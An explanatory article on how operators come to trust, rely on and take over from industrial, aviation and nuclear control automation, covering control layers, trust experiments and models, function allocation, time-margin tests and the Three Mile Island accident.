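# Operator trust in automated control systems: how predictability and transfer of control are established in industry

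## How operators share control with automation

Automatic control systems do most of the moment-to-moment work of flying an airliner, running a chemical plant or holding a nuclear reactor at a steady power, but a human operator, such as a pilot or a member of control-room staff, remains responsible for the machine. The controller is the equipment and software that move valves, motors or control surfaces to reach a goal. Operators have to judge when to leave a controller alone, when to correct it and when to take over, often with little time and incomplete information. Engineers, psychologists and safety regulators have worked for decades on how to make those judgements sound. Their work covers who may act on the machine and whose command takes priority, what evidence shows that a controller will behave as expected, how control is transferred, and why operators trust some controllers and switch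 others off.

### A control loop

The US Department of Energy's *Process Controls*, a training handbook for staff at nuclear facilities, uses a water tank to show how a controller works. Water enters the tank through a supply valve and flows out to the rest of the plant at a rate that varies. The operator chooses the level the tank should hold, which is called the setpoint. A sensor measures the level, the controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes how far open the valve should be, and the valve moves. The new flow changes the level, and the cycle repeats.

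In a closed loop, the controller's command reaches the valve without a person passing it on, and the effect shows up in the controller's next measurement. The handbook contrasts this with a pump that feeds chemicals into a water system at a speed an operator has set with a dial. If the water chemistry changes, the pump keeps running at the same speed until somebody turns the dial.

The controller's output is the command to the valve, usually between 0 and 100 percent. Say the setpoint is 60 percent of the tank's height and the level has fallen to 55. The simplest rule opens the valve in proportion to the five-point gap. But if the outflow has risen permanently, the valve must stay further open than before, and a proportional rule keeps it there only while a gap remains. The level therefore settles a little below 60. Plants had this problem in the 1920s, as Skogestad recounts in *Advanced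 control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), and someone had to correct the error by hand. Manufacturers then added a second term, which keeps moving the valve as long as any gap persists. A third term responds to how fast the level is changing and reduces overshoot. A controller with all three terms is called a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, and it is still the standard basic controller in industry.

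The Department of Energy handbook describes a control panel with a setpoint display, a needle showing the gap between setpoint and level, and an output meter. A switch selects either automatic mode, in which the controller computes the output, or manual mode, in which the operator sets the output with a knob and the controller's computation no longer reaches the valve. Both modes use the same sensor and valve. If the manual and automatic outputs differ at the moment of switching, the valve can jump, so changing modes needs its own procedure.

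### The layers around the loop

A large plant has hundreds of these loops. In the simplest plants, the operator chooses all their setpoints. Many plants add an optimising controller that adjusts the PID controllers' setpoints and leaves the valves to them. The most common type is model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the plant to forecast how levels, temperatures and flows will respond to setpoint changes, and chooses the changes with the best forecast result.

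Plants add the extra layer to make money. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), the main effect of PID control is technical, and the significant economic gain comes from optimising the setpoints. Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* describes the lower levels of control as necessary for every process plant and the upper levels as optional but profitable. Skogestad adds that most industrial plants have no separate program for economic optimisation at the top, so people do this by hand or engineers build it into the control layers.

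An extra layer of control also makes the plant's behaviour harder to understand. Suppose the optimising controller raises the tank's setpoint from 60 to 70 percent to build up a reserve. The valve opens even though the level was where the operator last wanted it. The operator can't find the reason in the basic loop and has to look at the optimising controller.

Stacked layers can also disturb each other. If the upper layer moves the setpoint again before the level has settled, each layer responds to an incomplete change in the other, and the level may swing. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond 4 to 10 times more slowly than the layer beneath it. The 4 comes from how a simple loop approaches a new setpoint. It follows the curve 1 − e^(−t/τ), where t is the time since the change and τ, the time constant, measures how slow the loop is. The level covers 63 percent of the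 distance after one time constant and 98 percent after four, so an upper layer that is four times slower acts when the lower layer has nearly settled. At a ratio of 3 or less, the layers typically begin to interact and control gets worse.

A separate protection system puts the plant in a safe state when a limit is crossed. It does not hold a setpoint or optimise the product. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the two main protection devices. A trip detects that the plant is leaving its safe limits and acts, for instance by shutting the inlet. An interlock blocks dangerous commands from either the controller or the operator.

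HSE expects protection to be sufficiently independent of the controller. For example, if the tank's level sensor sticks at 55 percent, the controller keeps opening the valve until the tank overflows. A trip that used the same sensor would not detect the problem, but one with its own float switch would close the inlet. For a control system that does not count as safety equipment, HSE accepts no claimed failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours. That is one failure in about eleven years for a single loop, but roughly one every six weeks for a site with a hundred loops at that limit. An alarm and an attentive operator are not enough protection by themselves, because HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action on 1 demand in 10, or 1 in 100 at best where alarms, instructions and training are exceptionally good.

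Aircraft and reactors have counterparts to each layer:

| Layer | Chemical plant | Airliner | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Control-room operator | Pilots | Control-room crew |
| Source of the setpoints | Operator or optimising controller | Pilots or the flight management system, which computes route, altitudes and speeds | Usually the crew, who choose the power level |
| Basic control | PID controllers on valves and pumps | Autopilot and autothrottle | Controllers for power, pressure and water level |
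| Protection | Trips and interlocks | Limits on speed, bank and angle of attack; stall protection | Protection system that inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction |

The match is inexact in places. On some airliners with electronic flight controls, the same computers that move the control surfaces also enforce the limits, so protection is less separate from control than HSE would expect in a chemical plant. In a reactor, the control rods serve two layers, because they absorb neutrons both to regulate power in normal running and to shut the reactor down in a trip.

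### From moving the machine to supervising it

Early chemical plants had one operator for each valve, according to Skogestad, and this soon became impractical. Once controllers took over the valves, the operator's job became what researchers call supervisory control. The operator sets goals and limits, and a computer with its own sensors and actuators runs the machine for a while under restricted conditions. Meanwhile the operator watches, changes the instructions from time to time, and takes direct control when necessary. (Process engineers also use "supervisory control" for the automatic layer that moves setpoints. In research on operators, the term means the person's job.)

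As early as 1983, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described the human role as moving "from that of continuous control element to that of supervisor". The NRC review *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025) quotes that line and finds the same pressure in today's reactor designs. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, expect operators of advanced reactors to perform few manual actions in routine operation and instead to monitor, diagnose and manage exceptions.

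Supervising an automated plant is difficult. Operators of older plants could hear a pump labouring or feel a vibration, whereas a supervisor at a screen has only the information it displays. Workload also becomes uneven. Morrow and Hughes Green describe long periods of low engagement followed by sudden spikes in demand when something goes wrong, a pattern they already see in current plants and expect to grow. Manual skills fade when operators seldom use them.

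The Department of Energy handbook states that operators remain responsible for the facility under automatic control, and that those who understand how the control system works can usually tell better whether it is working properly. It also says they must be able to run the process by hand if the control system fails. Operators therefore have to take over in the worst conditions, with little practice at manual control. Some proposed reactors would avoid this problem by leaving operators little more than a manual shutdown. Others combine a high degree of autonomy with an expectation that operators will step in when something unforeseen happens, which Morrow and Hughes Green regard as a markedly different challenge for operators.

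### A scale of authority

Authority is the permission and the technical ability to act on the machine, including whose command wins in a conflict. It comes in degrees. A simple scale has five steps, which the tank again illustrates:

1. The machine informs. The display shows that the level has fallen to 55 percent, and the operator decides what to do.
2. The machine recommends. The display proposes opening the valve to 70 percent, and the operator moves the valve or leaves it.
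3. The machine acts after consent. The software prepares the command and sends it once the operator presses a button.
4. The machine acts unless vetoed. The software announces the command and sends it after thirty seconds unless the operator cancels.
5. The machine acts alone. The valve moves, and the operator may see the change on the display afterwards.

Consent and veto rules can look almost identical on a screen, but they have different effects when an operator is busy, confused or out of the room and does not respond. The machine waits under a consent rule and goes ahead under a veto rule. Which rule is safer depends on whether a wrong action or a late one would do more damage.

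The five steps condense a longer scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulator arms. Similar scales still dominate research on dividing tasks between people and machines. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* covers 123 works on the subject, and 112 of them discuss levels of automation.

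A single step rarely describes a whole plant. The NRC review gives the example of a ruptured tube in a steam generator, the vessel where hot reactor water boils a separate supply of water into steam. The reactor will probably trip automatically, which is the "acts alone" step, with the operator as backup. The operator then follows a written procedure to isolate the damaged steam generator and commands the valves. Throughout, natural circulation of the water cools the core without any command. Whoever divides control this way has to choose a step for each function and, often, for each operating condition.

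An AI copilot is software that uses a large language model or a similar general-purpose model to advise an operator or to act on a machine through the machine's control system. Its owners can configure it for any step on the scale, from explaining an alarm to changing setpoints on its own.

### Trust, reliance and predictability

Giving a controller permission to act achieves little if the operator keeps it switched off, and is dangerous if the operator leaves it on whatever happens. Much of the research on this choice uses definitions from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). The paper defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator who could check every valve movement in advance, or who would lose nothing if the controller failed, would not need to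 trust it.

Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the level controller in automatic instead of switching to manual. Trust influences that choice but does not determine it. Lee and See describe operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect the choice, so an overloaded operator may leave a distrusted controller on. How often operators use a controller is therefore weak evidence of how much they trust it, and experimenters usually measure the two separately.

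Calibrated trust matches what the automation can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the automation's capability, leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Distrust, which falls short of the capability, leads to disuse. Lee and See cite Shoshana Zuboff's field research from the 1980s, in which some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of the benefit.

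Well-calibrated trust also changes with operating conditions. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how closely trust matches a particular function or mode and how closely it follows changes from moment to moment. An operator may be right to trust the level controller in steady running and to distrust it during start-up, when flows are far outside the range it was tuned for, so a single opinion of the automation would be wrong in one of those conditions.

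Predictability is the degree to which an operator can anticipate what the controller will do. Lee and See take the term from research on close relationships, where predictability forms the early basis of trust, before dependability and faith. Predictability is separate from good performance. The proportional controller of the 1920s always left the level a little off target, but an operator who knew this could correct for it every time. An optimising controller may hold the plant closer to its best point and still make moves that the operator cannot foresee. During a disturbance, such a move can be hard to tell from a fault.

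## What makes operators trust a controller and use it

Much of the evidence on operators' trust comes from a simulated milk plant. In a simulation, researchers can make a controller err by a known amount at a known time and then ask the operators what they think of it, which would hardly be possible in a working plant. Psychologists began these experiments in the late 1980s, and others were still repeating them three decades later.

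### The milk plant

For her doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation from the best-known experiment so that she could repeat it. In the simulation, raw milk collects in a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater between 70 and 85 °C counts as pasteurised. Cooler milk returns to the vat and hotter milk goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much as possible without emptying the vat, which would crash the plant. The operator must adjust the heater by hand throughout, but can either type in a pump rate or let a controller match it to the milk flowing in.

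In the original experiment (Muir and Moray, 1996, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*), six male engineering students ran nine versions of the plant. The pump delivered exactly the requested flow, 10 percent too much, or an amount that varied randomly around the target. Its display was likewise accurate, wrong by a constant error, or wrong by a random one. After each run, the students rated how much they trusted the pump.

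The students' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even an error that did not affect the plant's overall performance. A constant error reduced their trust less than a random one, presumably because operators can learn to correct for an error that stays the same. Plant managers may therefore have reason to repair a small fault solely to maintain operators' trust.

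When students lost trust in one function of an automatic component, they also lost trust in its other functions, but not in independent components. For example, in one of Jieun Lee's replications, operators rated their trust in the pump's control at 69 out of 100 when the display was randomly wrong and 81 when it was accurate, although the display did not affect the flow that the pump delivered.

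Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it. Operators also monitored automation less the more they trusted it, which is a safety concern.

### Losing trust and regaining it

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments on a pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. (He is not Jieun Lee, and later wrote the standard definition of trust with See.) In the first experiment, some faults passed quickly and others persisted. Both kinds affected trust gradually over several trials, so an operator's trust at any moment reflected what the controller had been doing for some time.

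Bad experiences seem to affect trust more than good ones. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people completed 40 trials in which an automatic aid helped them recognise images they had seen earlier. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. They also showed outcome bias, which means judging advice by its result, even when it was sound at the time. An operator with this bias would trust a controller less after a disturbance led to a bad result, even if the controller had acted correctly. The task had little in common with running a plant, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

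Evidence on whether trust recovers after a fault is mixed. According to Jieun Lee's review, trust in the milk plant was lowest when a fault began and then rose while the fault continued, perhaps because operators had learned to work around it, but it did not return to its earlier level. In her own driving simulator experiment with 56 drivers, trust lost after a failure came back with further fault-free driving. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, describe the same disagreement in earlier work. Trust in an automatic pump did not recover fully when the pump became more reliable, but people in other studies went back to using repaired automation immediately. Gao and Lee suggest that the difference depends on whether operators can see how well the automation is working while they are not using it.

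### Trust compared with self-confidence

An operator who distrusts a controller may still use it if the alternative is worse. In his second experiment, John Lee asked operators to rate their confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. A statistical model that combined these ratings with each person's standing bias for or against automation accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in use of the three controllers. (At 100 percent, a model reproduces every difference in use; at 0 percent, it does no better than guessing the average.) The third experiment gave similar results under different faults, and the biases matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

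These figures are high for a study of human choices, but trust and self-confidence do not fully account for them. Gao and Lee explain that in this kind of model, the use of automatic control also depends on its previous use. People tend to carry on with what they were doing, so past use predicts present use whatever their reasons.

In Jieun Lee's second replication, ten operators rated their trust and self-confidence in 90 plant sessions. They kept the pump in automatic 25 percent of the time in the 49 sessions where self-confidence exceeded trust, and 31 percent of the time in the 33 sessions where trust was higher. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

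### What early trust rests on

Before the milk plant experiments, Muir had proposed that trust in a machine grows in the same order as trust in close relationships, from predictability to dependability to faith. The questionnaire covered all three by asking whether participants could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment, could count on it to do its job, and believed it would cope with conditions it had not yet met. The original experiment found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust early on, dependability later, and predictability last. Other researchers have cited this result widely.

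The original result did not replicate when Jieun Lee ran the experiment again, first with twelve male students and then with six women and six men from engineering courses. Journal versions followed in 2021 and 2022. After the operators first used the automatic pump, their ratings of dependability accounted for 90 percent of the variance in overall trust in the first replication and 86 percent in the second. Faith accounted for 45 and 16 percent, and predictability for 42 and 31 percent. Dependability continued to account for the most variance throughout the first replication, but in the second, faith accounted for more at the end of training.

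| | Original experiment | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the analysis | 6 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Best early predictor of overall trust | Faith | Dependability | Dependability |
| Average share of time in automatic | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Correlation between trust and use of automatic | High | 0.31 | 0.09 |

So the claim that trust in machines starts with faith looks wrong, or at least not general. The case that it starts with dependability instead is weaker than it looks from the percentages. "Can you count on the pump to do its job?" is nearly the same question as "Do you trust the pump?", so people would probably answer them alike. In the first replication, ratings of dependability and predictability also overlapped so much at two of the four measuring points that the analysis could not cleanly separate their effects. And with only nine or ten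 operators, one unusual person can change the result. Operators' ratings of predictability were a poor guide to their early trust, but this does not show that predictable behaviour is unimportant to them.

The bottom row of the table matters more for inferring trust from use. The original experiment found a strong link between the two, but the link was modest in the first replication and close to zero in the second. Operators also differed in ways the averages don't show. Of the nine in the first replication, three ran the pump only by hand and three used only the automatic mode. Jieun Lee thinks greater familiarity with automation since the 1980s may explain the rise in automatic control. She also thinks her operators may have found manual control hard and doubted their own ability, which would fit the 64 percent without any change in trust.

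The two groups who stuck to one mode seem to have judged the pump by different standards. Overall trust was most closely related to whether the pump delivered the requested flow among operators who ran it by hand, while among those who left it in automatic, trust was related to whether it kept the vat at the right volume. This makes sense because operators who give no commands can judge only the result.

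### A model of belief, trust and switching

Gao and Lee turned these findings into a model that predicts when an operator will switch a controller on or off. It starts with the controller's true capability, C, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator cannot know C directly and holds a belief about it, B. When the controller's performance is visible, each observation n moves the belief part of the way towards the truth:

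B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × (C(n−1) − B(n−1))

The learning rate is 1/b₁, where b₁ is at least 1. When b₁ = 1, the display conveys capability perfectly and the operator's belief matches it in one step. Poorer displays have a larger b₁, and at 100 or more the simulated operator's belief barely responds to a gradual change in capability.

Trust, T, follows belief with a further delay:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + ε

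Here s sets how much weight new information gets, and ε is a random term for everything else that affects trust. Self-confidence, S, follows the operator's belief about their own manual ability, M, in the same way:

S(n) = (1 − s) × S(n−1) + s × M(n) + ε

The operator's preference for automatic control is T − S. Operators switch from manual to automatic when this preference rises above a threshold, θ, and from automatic to manual when it falls below −θ. Between the two thresholds, they stay in their current mode.

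An example with invented numbers shows the delays. Suppose an operator runs the plant by hand and can see how well the controller would have done. The controller's capability is 0.9, but the operator's belief about that capability and trust in the controller both start at 0.5. The learning rate is 0.3 (b₁ is about 3.3), s is 0.5, self-confidence stays at 0.6, the threshold is 0.1, and the random term is zero.

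| Observation | Belief | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.100 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.560 | −0.040 |
| 2 | 0.704 | 0.632 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.763 | 0.697 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.151 |

After one observation, the operator believes the controller is better than they are (0.62 against 0.6), but they switch to automatic only after the fourth. The delay is more dangerous when the controller fails. With the same settings, if belief and trust have both reached 0.9 and a fault then cuts the controller's capability to 0.2, the operator leaves the controller on until the fourth observation.

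Now suppose that capability shows only while the controller is in use. An operator who leaves it off gets no new information, and a different rule applies:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) × (B(0) − B(n−1))

Belief drifts back towards its starting value, B(0), at a rate set by b₀. The operator in the example started at 0.5, so their belief stays at 0.5, their preference stays at −0.1, and they never switch to the controller, even though it is much better than they are. Someone who turned a controller off after a fault is in a similar position once engineers have repaired it. If they started with a good opinion of it, their belief drifts back towards that opinion and they may try it again, but if they started as a sceptic, only the random term can lead them to do so.

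In Gao and Lee's simulations, operators who could always see the automation's capability returned to it sooner after a fault, while those who could not tended to stay in manual control. Gao and Lee use this difference to explain the conflicting evidence on recovery. It is also one reason to run a controller in shadow mode, where it computes commands from live data but does not send them to the machine.

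Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who had run a simulated juice pasteuriser in four-minute trials over three days, with faults in either the automatic or the manual controls. Some heard sounds linked to the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. The informative sounds correspond to a better display, so they set b₁ to 2 for that group and 10 for the other. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance in how people divided their time between automatic and manual control.

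The threshold was essential to this fit because people usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and without it the simulated operators switched constantly. The simulated relation between preference and use is therefore steep, so small changes in trust near the crossing point can produce large changes in use. With trust and self-confidence equal, the fitted curve gives a 61 percent chance of automatic control, because these operators favoured automation. The chance rises to 88 percent when trust is 0.3 higher and drops to 25 percent when it is 0.3 lower.

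The delay in trust has weaker support. When Gao and Lee removed it in one of the four conditions by setting s to 1, the fit fell only from 79 to 77 percent, so delayed belief and the threshold may be enough to explain most of the slowness in people's reliance. Gao and Lee also chose several settings to fit the same data, so the percentages do not measure how well the model would predict a new group of operators. Belief rises and falls at the same rate in the model, which does not account for the finding that failures count for more than successes. Gao and Lee acknowledge that a complex controller's capability is hard to express as one number and that many systems offer more choices than automatic or manual.

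### Signallers at work

Jieun Lee suggests that laboratory results may differ from those of a 2018 field study of British rail signallers because students who waste simulated milk in the laboratory face no danger. The signallers worked with Automated Route Setting, a controller that uses the timetable to set each train's route and decides which train goes first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next. Signallers rarely turn it off. More often, they block it on one section of track or set a route before it can.

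Researchers watched 21 men, each with at least five years' experience of the system, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes each and noted every five seconds what the signaller was doing. On average, the signallers spent 48 percent of the time monitoring, 9 percent intervening, and 22 percent in quiet time, doing nothing related to signalling. Among individuals, quiet time ranged from 4 to 66 percent and intervention from 1 to 19 percent, even though signallers at the same workstation handled nearly the same trains.

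Afterwards the signallers filled in a questionnaire with 19 statements about the system. The researchers compared five people who intervened a lot with eight who intervened little. Those who intervened little agreed more strongly that they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought it was. Understanding was the strongest dimension, and the researchers proposed that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence for real safety-critical automation.

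That conclusion is stronger than the study's design supports. All the signallers agreed that the system performed well in normal running and badly during disruption, so their views of its performance cannot explain why some intervened more than others. In the milk plant, the researchers varied the automation's competence, so they could test whether it mattered. The two sets of results are compatible, because an unreliable controller may lose everyone's trust, while among people working with the same reliable controller, understanding distinguishes those who leave it alone from those who step in.

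The study also cannot show what causes what. Understanding may lead signallers to intervene less, or a third factor, such as temperament, may affect both. Signallers can also intervene to make a skilled, timely correction rather than out of distrust. The groups were small, and the researchers compared them on 19 statements for each of three behaviours. If there were no real differences, about three of those 57 comparisons would pass the usual statistical test by chance. Nine passed, which suggests that some of the differences are real but leaves doubt about any single statement.

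The field data also contradict the laboratory finding that trust is related to monitoring. Signallers who monitored the automation a lot and those who monitored it little rated their trust in it similarly. No signaller left a workstation for as long as three minutes, so perhaps people responsible for real trains keep watching however much they trust the automation.

### Learning a tool's weak spots together

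Experienced operators know much more about their automation than their overall level of trust shows. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed work in two UK air traffic operations rooms and talked with 12 air traffic controllers, the operators in this case. Their tools include software that warns when two aircraft may come too close. One air traffic controller said that at least half of the conflicts one tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Another judged a tool to be right 90 percent of the time and knew the situations in which it had caught them out before.

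Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge of where a tool is more and less reliable its "trust contours". They conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as its users know where it is weak. The conversations show how air traffic controllers think about their tools, but the percentages are personal impressions. The researchers did not check them against records of warnings, so they cannot tell whether controllers who have become good at ignoring false alarms also ignore some true ones.

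Users can judge warning software more easily than a controller that moves a valve, because they can compare its warnings with what happens on the radar whether or not they act on them. In Gao and Lee's terms, the software's capability is visible even when nobody relies on it, so people have many chances to correct their beliefs about it.

Air traffic controllers also learn from each other. They work in "watches", groups that share the same shift pattern, and swap tips about what each tool does well. Different watches use the same equipment in different ways. These differences may be harmless, but controllers can pass on mistaken beliefs about a tool as easily as correct ones.

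Renata and Lee (2026), in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, simulated how this kind of exchange affects trust when team members take turns using the automation and talk to each other about it. Team members' trust did not converge over time, which matched data from human teams. Earlier research had assumed that a team's trust settles at a common level, but most of those studies lasted only hours or days. In the simulation, small early differences could lead to different final levels of trust, so two crews with the same controller and the same training could come to rely on it quite differently. For long missions, Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs, or a shared display of how the automation has performed, so that team members can compare opinions using the same evidence.

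## Deciding what the controller may do and who can overrule it

Before a crew can trust a controller with a job, engineers have to decide which jobs to give it, a step they call function allocation. They list every action the plant needs, from holding a tank level to shutting down in an emergency, and assign each one to a person, a controller, a protection system or some combination. They also decide which command takes effect when two conflict.

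### Dividing up the work

The best-known tool for dividing work between people and machines is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951, in a report on air traffic control. It covers what people do better, such as recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement, and what machines do better, such as reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating a routine task and calculating.

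The list is a poor way to design a plant, although it is easy to use. NRC staff point out in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* that it never gave designers a systematic method for complex systems, and that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. Many tasks can't be assigned wholly to people or machines. A computerised procedure, for instance, can collect and evaluate plant data while an operator oversees it. The list also doesn't account for how reassigning one task changes others. An operator who no longer controls a valve has to supervise the controller instead.

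It is more useful to take each action in turn and ask how fast it must happen, how bad an error would be, and who has the information to do it well. For the water tank, the answers might look like this:

| Action | How fast | If it goes wrong | Who has the information | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the level | Continuously | Small error, easy to correct | Level sensor | Controller, acting alone |
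| Raise the setpoint to build a reserve | Within the hour | Lost production | Optimising controller and operator, each in part | Controller recommends, operator consents |
| Close the inlet before an overflow | Within a minute | Overflow, or a needless stop | Separate float switch | Protection system, acting alone |
| Restart after a trip | No deadline | Second overflow if the fault remains | Operator, who can send someone to look | Operator, with an interlock that blocks a restart while the level is high |

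The setpoint change is the hardest of these to assign because the optimising controller has the flow forecasts, but only the operator knows that a mechanic is about to open a pump downstream. Requiring the operator's consent before the change uses both pieces of information, provided there is time to get it.

Sometimes an action must happen within seconds but depends on information that only a person has. Neither the controller nor the person can be relied on to take it, so the designer has to change the plant, perhaps by adding a sensor that gives the controller the missing information or a larger tank that gives the person more time.

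Reactor designers can also rely on physics for a safety function. In large water-cooled reactors, the nuclear reaction slows down as the reactor gets hotter, which prevents a runaway without any equipment or command. The NRC review calls this an inherent safety characteristic and distinguishes it from a passive safety feature, which is equipment that works through gravity, natural circulation or pressure differences. Passive features need no operator during an accident, but they depend on people beforehand. A maintenance worker who leaves the wrong valve closed can stop natural circulation from cooling the core.

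### Whether a person has enough time

A designer may give an action to a person only if it passes a time test:

time available > detection + diagnosis + action + plant response + margin

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) defines most of these terms. It covers actions that operators take outside the main control room during a fire, but the definitions apply more widely. The time available runs from the cue for the action, such as an alarm, to the point when harm would occur if nobody acted. Diagnosis includes the decision to act. The action includes fetching equipment, travelling to the right place and checking the effect. Plant response is the delay before the action takes effect, for instance while a large valve opens.

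A job that worried US regulators in the 1970s shows how the test works. After a pipe break in some reactors, emergency pumps first inject water from a storage tank. Before the tank runs dry, the pumps must switch to the water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, some plants relied on operators to make the switch by hand, and how long they had depended on the size of the break.

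Suppose the tank holds 1,200 cubic metres and an alarm sounds when 300 are left. A crew typically takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to diagnose and decide, and 5 to reposition the valves, and the new flow takes 2 minutes to establish. The total is 12 minutes. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the table.)

| Break | Flow from the tank (m³ per minute) | Minutes from alarm to empty tank | Minutes to spare | Chance the crew is too slow |
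|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 30 | 10 | −2 | 85% |
| Medium | 15 | 20 | 8 | 3% |
| Small | 5 | 60 | 48 | About 1 in a million |

The large break fails the test outright. The medium break leaves 20 minutes for a 12-minute task, so it passes only if an 8-minute margin is enough. It would fail under a rule requiring a margin as long as the task itself, because that would take 24 minutes.

The last column shows why a margin is necessary. It comes from a method called HCR/ORE, one of those in Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*. The method uses the median response time, which half of all crews exceed, so a crew with no margin would be too slow about half the time. The usual formula is

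P(too slow) = 1 − Φ(ln(T / T½) / σ)

Here T is the time left for detection and diagnosis after subtracting the time for action and plant response, T½ is the median time crews take to detect and diagnose the problem, σ measures how much crews differ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the medium break, T is 20 − 7 = 13 minutes and T½ is 5 minutes. With σ at 0.5, the chance that a crew is too slow is 2.8 percent.

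The figure for the small break is not a believable failure rate because the formula covers only failures to act in time. A crew with an hour to spare is far more likely to fail by misunderstanding what is happening.

NUREG-1852 distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if operators succeed within the available time in one attempt out of three, but it is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under somewhat varying conditions. The NRC therefore puts weight on timed demonstrations in which operators perform as much of the real action as possible.

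An action that fails the time test can sometimes be changed so that it passes. Moving the alarm from 300 to 600 cubic metres doubles the time available, so the crew has 20 minutes in the large break. If a single button then moves all the valves, the action might take 1 minute instead of 5. The whole task would take 8 minutes, or 16 with an equal margin, so the crew would have enough time even in the large break. Another remedy is to remove the need for a diagnosis. NUREG-1852 describes preventive actions, which operators take as soon as they have detected and located a fire, without waiting to see whether it damages anything.

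Designers also use fixed minimum times for operator action, because they cannot time a crew in a control room that has not been built. In its guide *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, expects automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. The guide also quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency's examples of minimum times to assume in a conservative analysis, which are 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out in the plant.

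Whether a design meets the 30-minute rule can depend on when the count starts. European regulators count from the event that began the accident, while ONR counts from when the operator is made aware of it. In the large break, the tank runs dry 40 minutes after injection begins, but the crew gets its cue to switch over only 10 minutes before that. ONR also accepts that there may be good reasons not to use the 30-minute figure at simpler facilities. For probabilistic risk studies, it wants a best estimate of the time instead.

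ANSI/ANS-58.8, the main American standard on the timing of manual actions at nuclear plants, has moved from fixed times towards measured ones. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the 1984 edition as simple timing requirements for choosing, early in design, between operator action and automatic protection. Those times were design minimums. According to the text of an earlier edition, reproduced by GlobalSpec, they were not meant for working out how long operators really take. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the time limits on manual actions throughout a plant's life.

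### Who wins a conflict

Aviation and nuclear power appear to have opposite rules for a conflict between a person and an automatic system. An airline pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough on the controls can overpower the autopilot, and on many aircraft types this also disengages it. The autopilot follows a target altitude and heading but cannot detect a storm ahead, so it makes sense for the pilot's command to take priority.

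In a reactor, the protection system has priority over the operator at first. IEEE 603, the engineering standard for nuclear safety systems that US regulations adopt, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. An operator must then act deliberately to return the system to normal. This rule prevents an intermittent signal or a hasty operator from leaving pumps and valves halfway through a sequence. Similarly, ONR's principle is that operators should be able to start safety functions but not negate a correct safety action.

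The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 exposed a gap in this principle. A relief valve at the top of the reactor's cooling system stuck open and let water escape. About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure caused the protection system to start the emergency cooling pumps. Less than three minutes later, operators shut off one pump and cut back the flow from the other. They judged how much water the system held mainly by the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. That level was rising, and their training had taught them to fear overfilling the tank. But steam from water boiling elsewhere in the system was pushing the level up. A light on the control panel also suggested that the relief valve had closed, although it showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The leak continued for more than two hours, and about half the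 core melted.

At Three Mile Island, the protective action had run to completion in the standard's sense, because the pumps had started and water was flowing. A completion rule ensures that a sequence finishes, but it does not specify how long the plant will need the result. The word "correct" in ONR's principle raises a similar difficulty, since the operators thought the extra water was a mistake. They also had plenty of time, so the time test would not have caught the problem.

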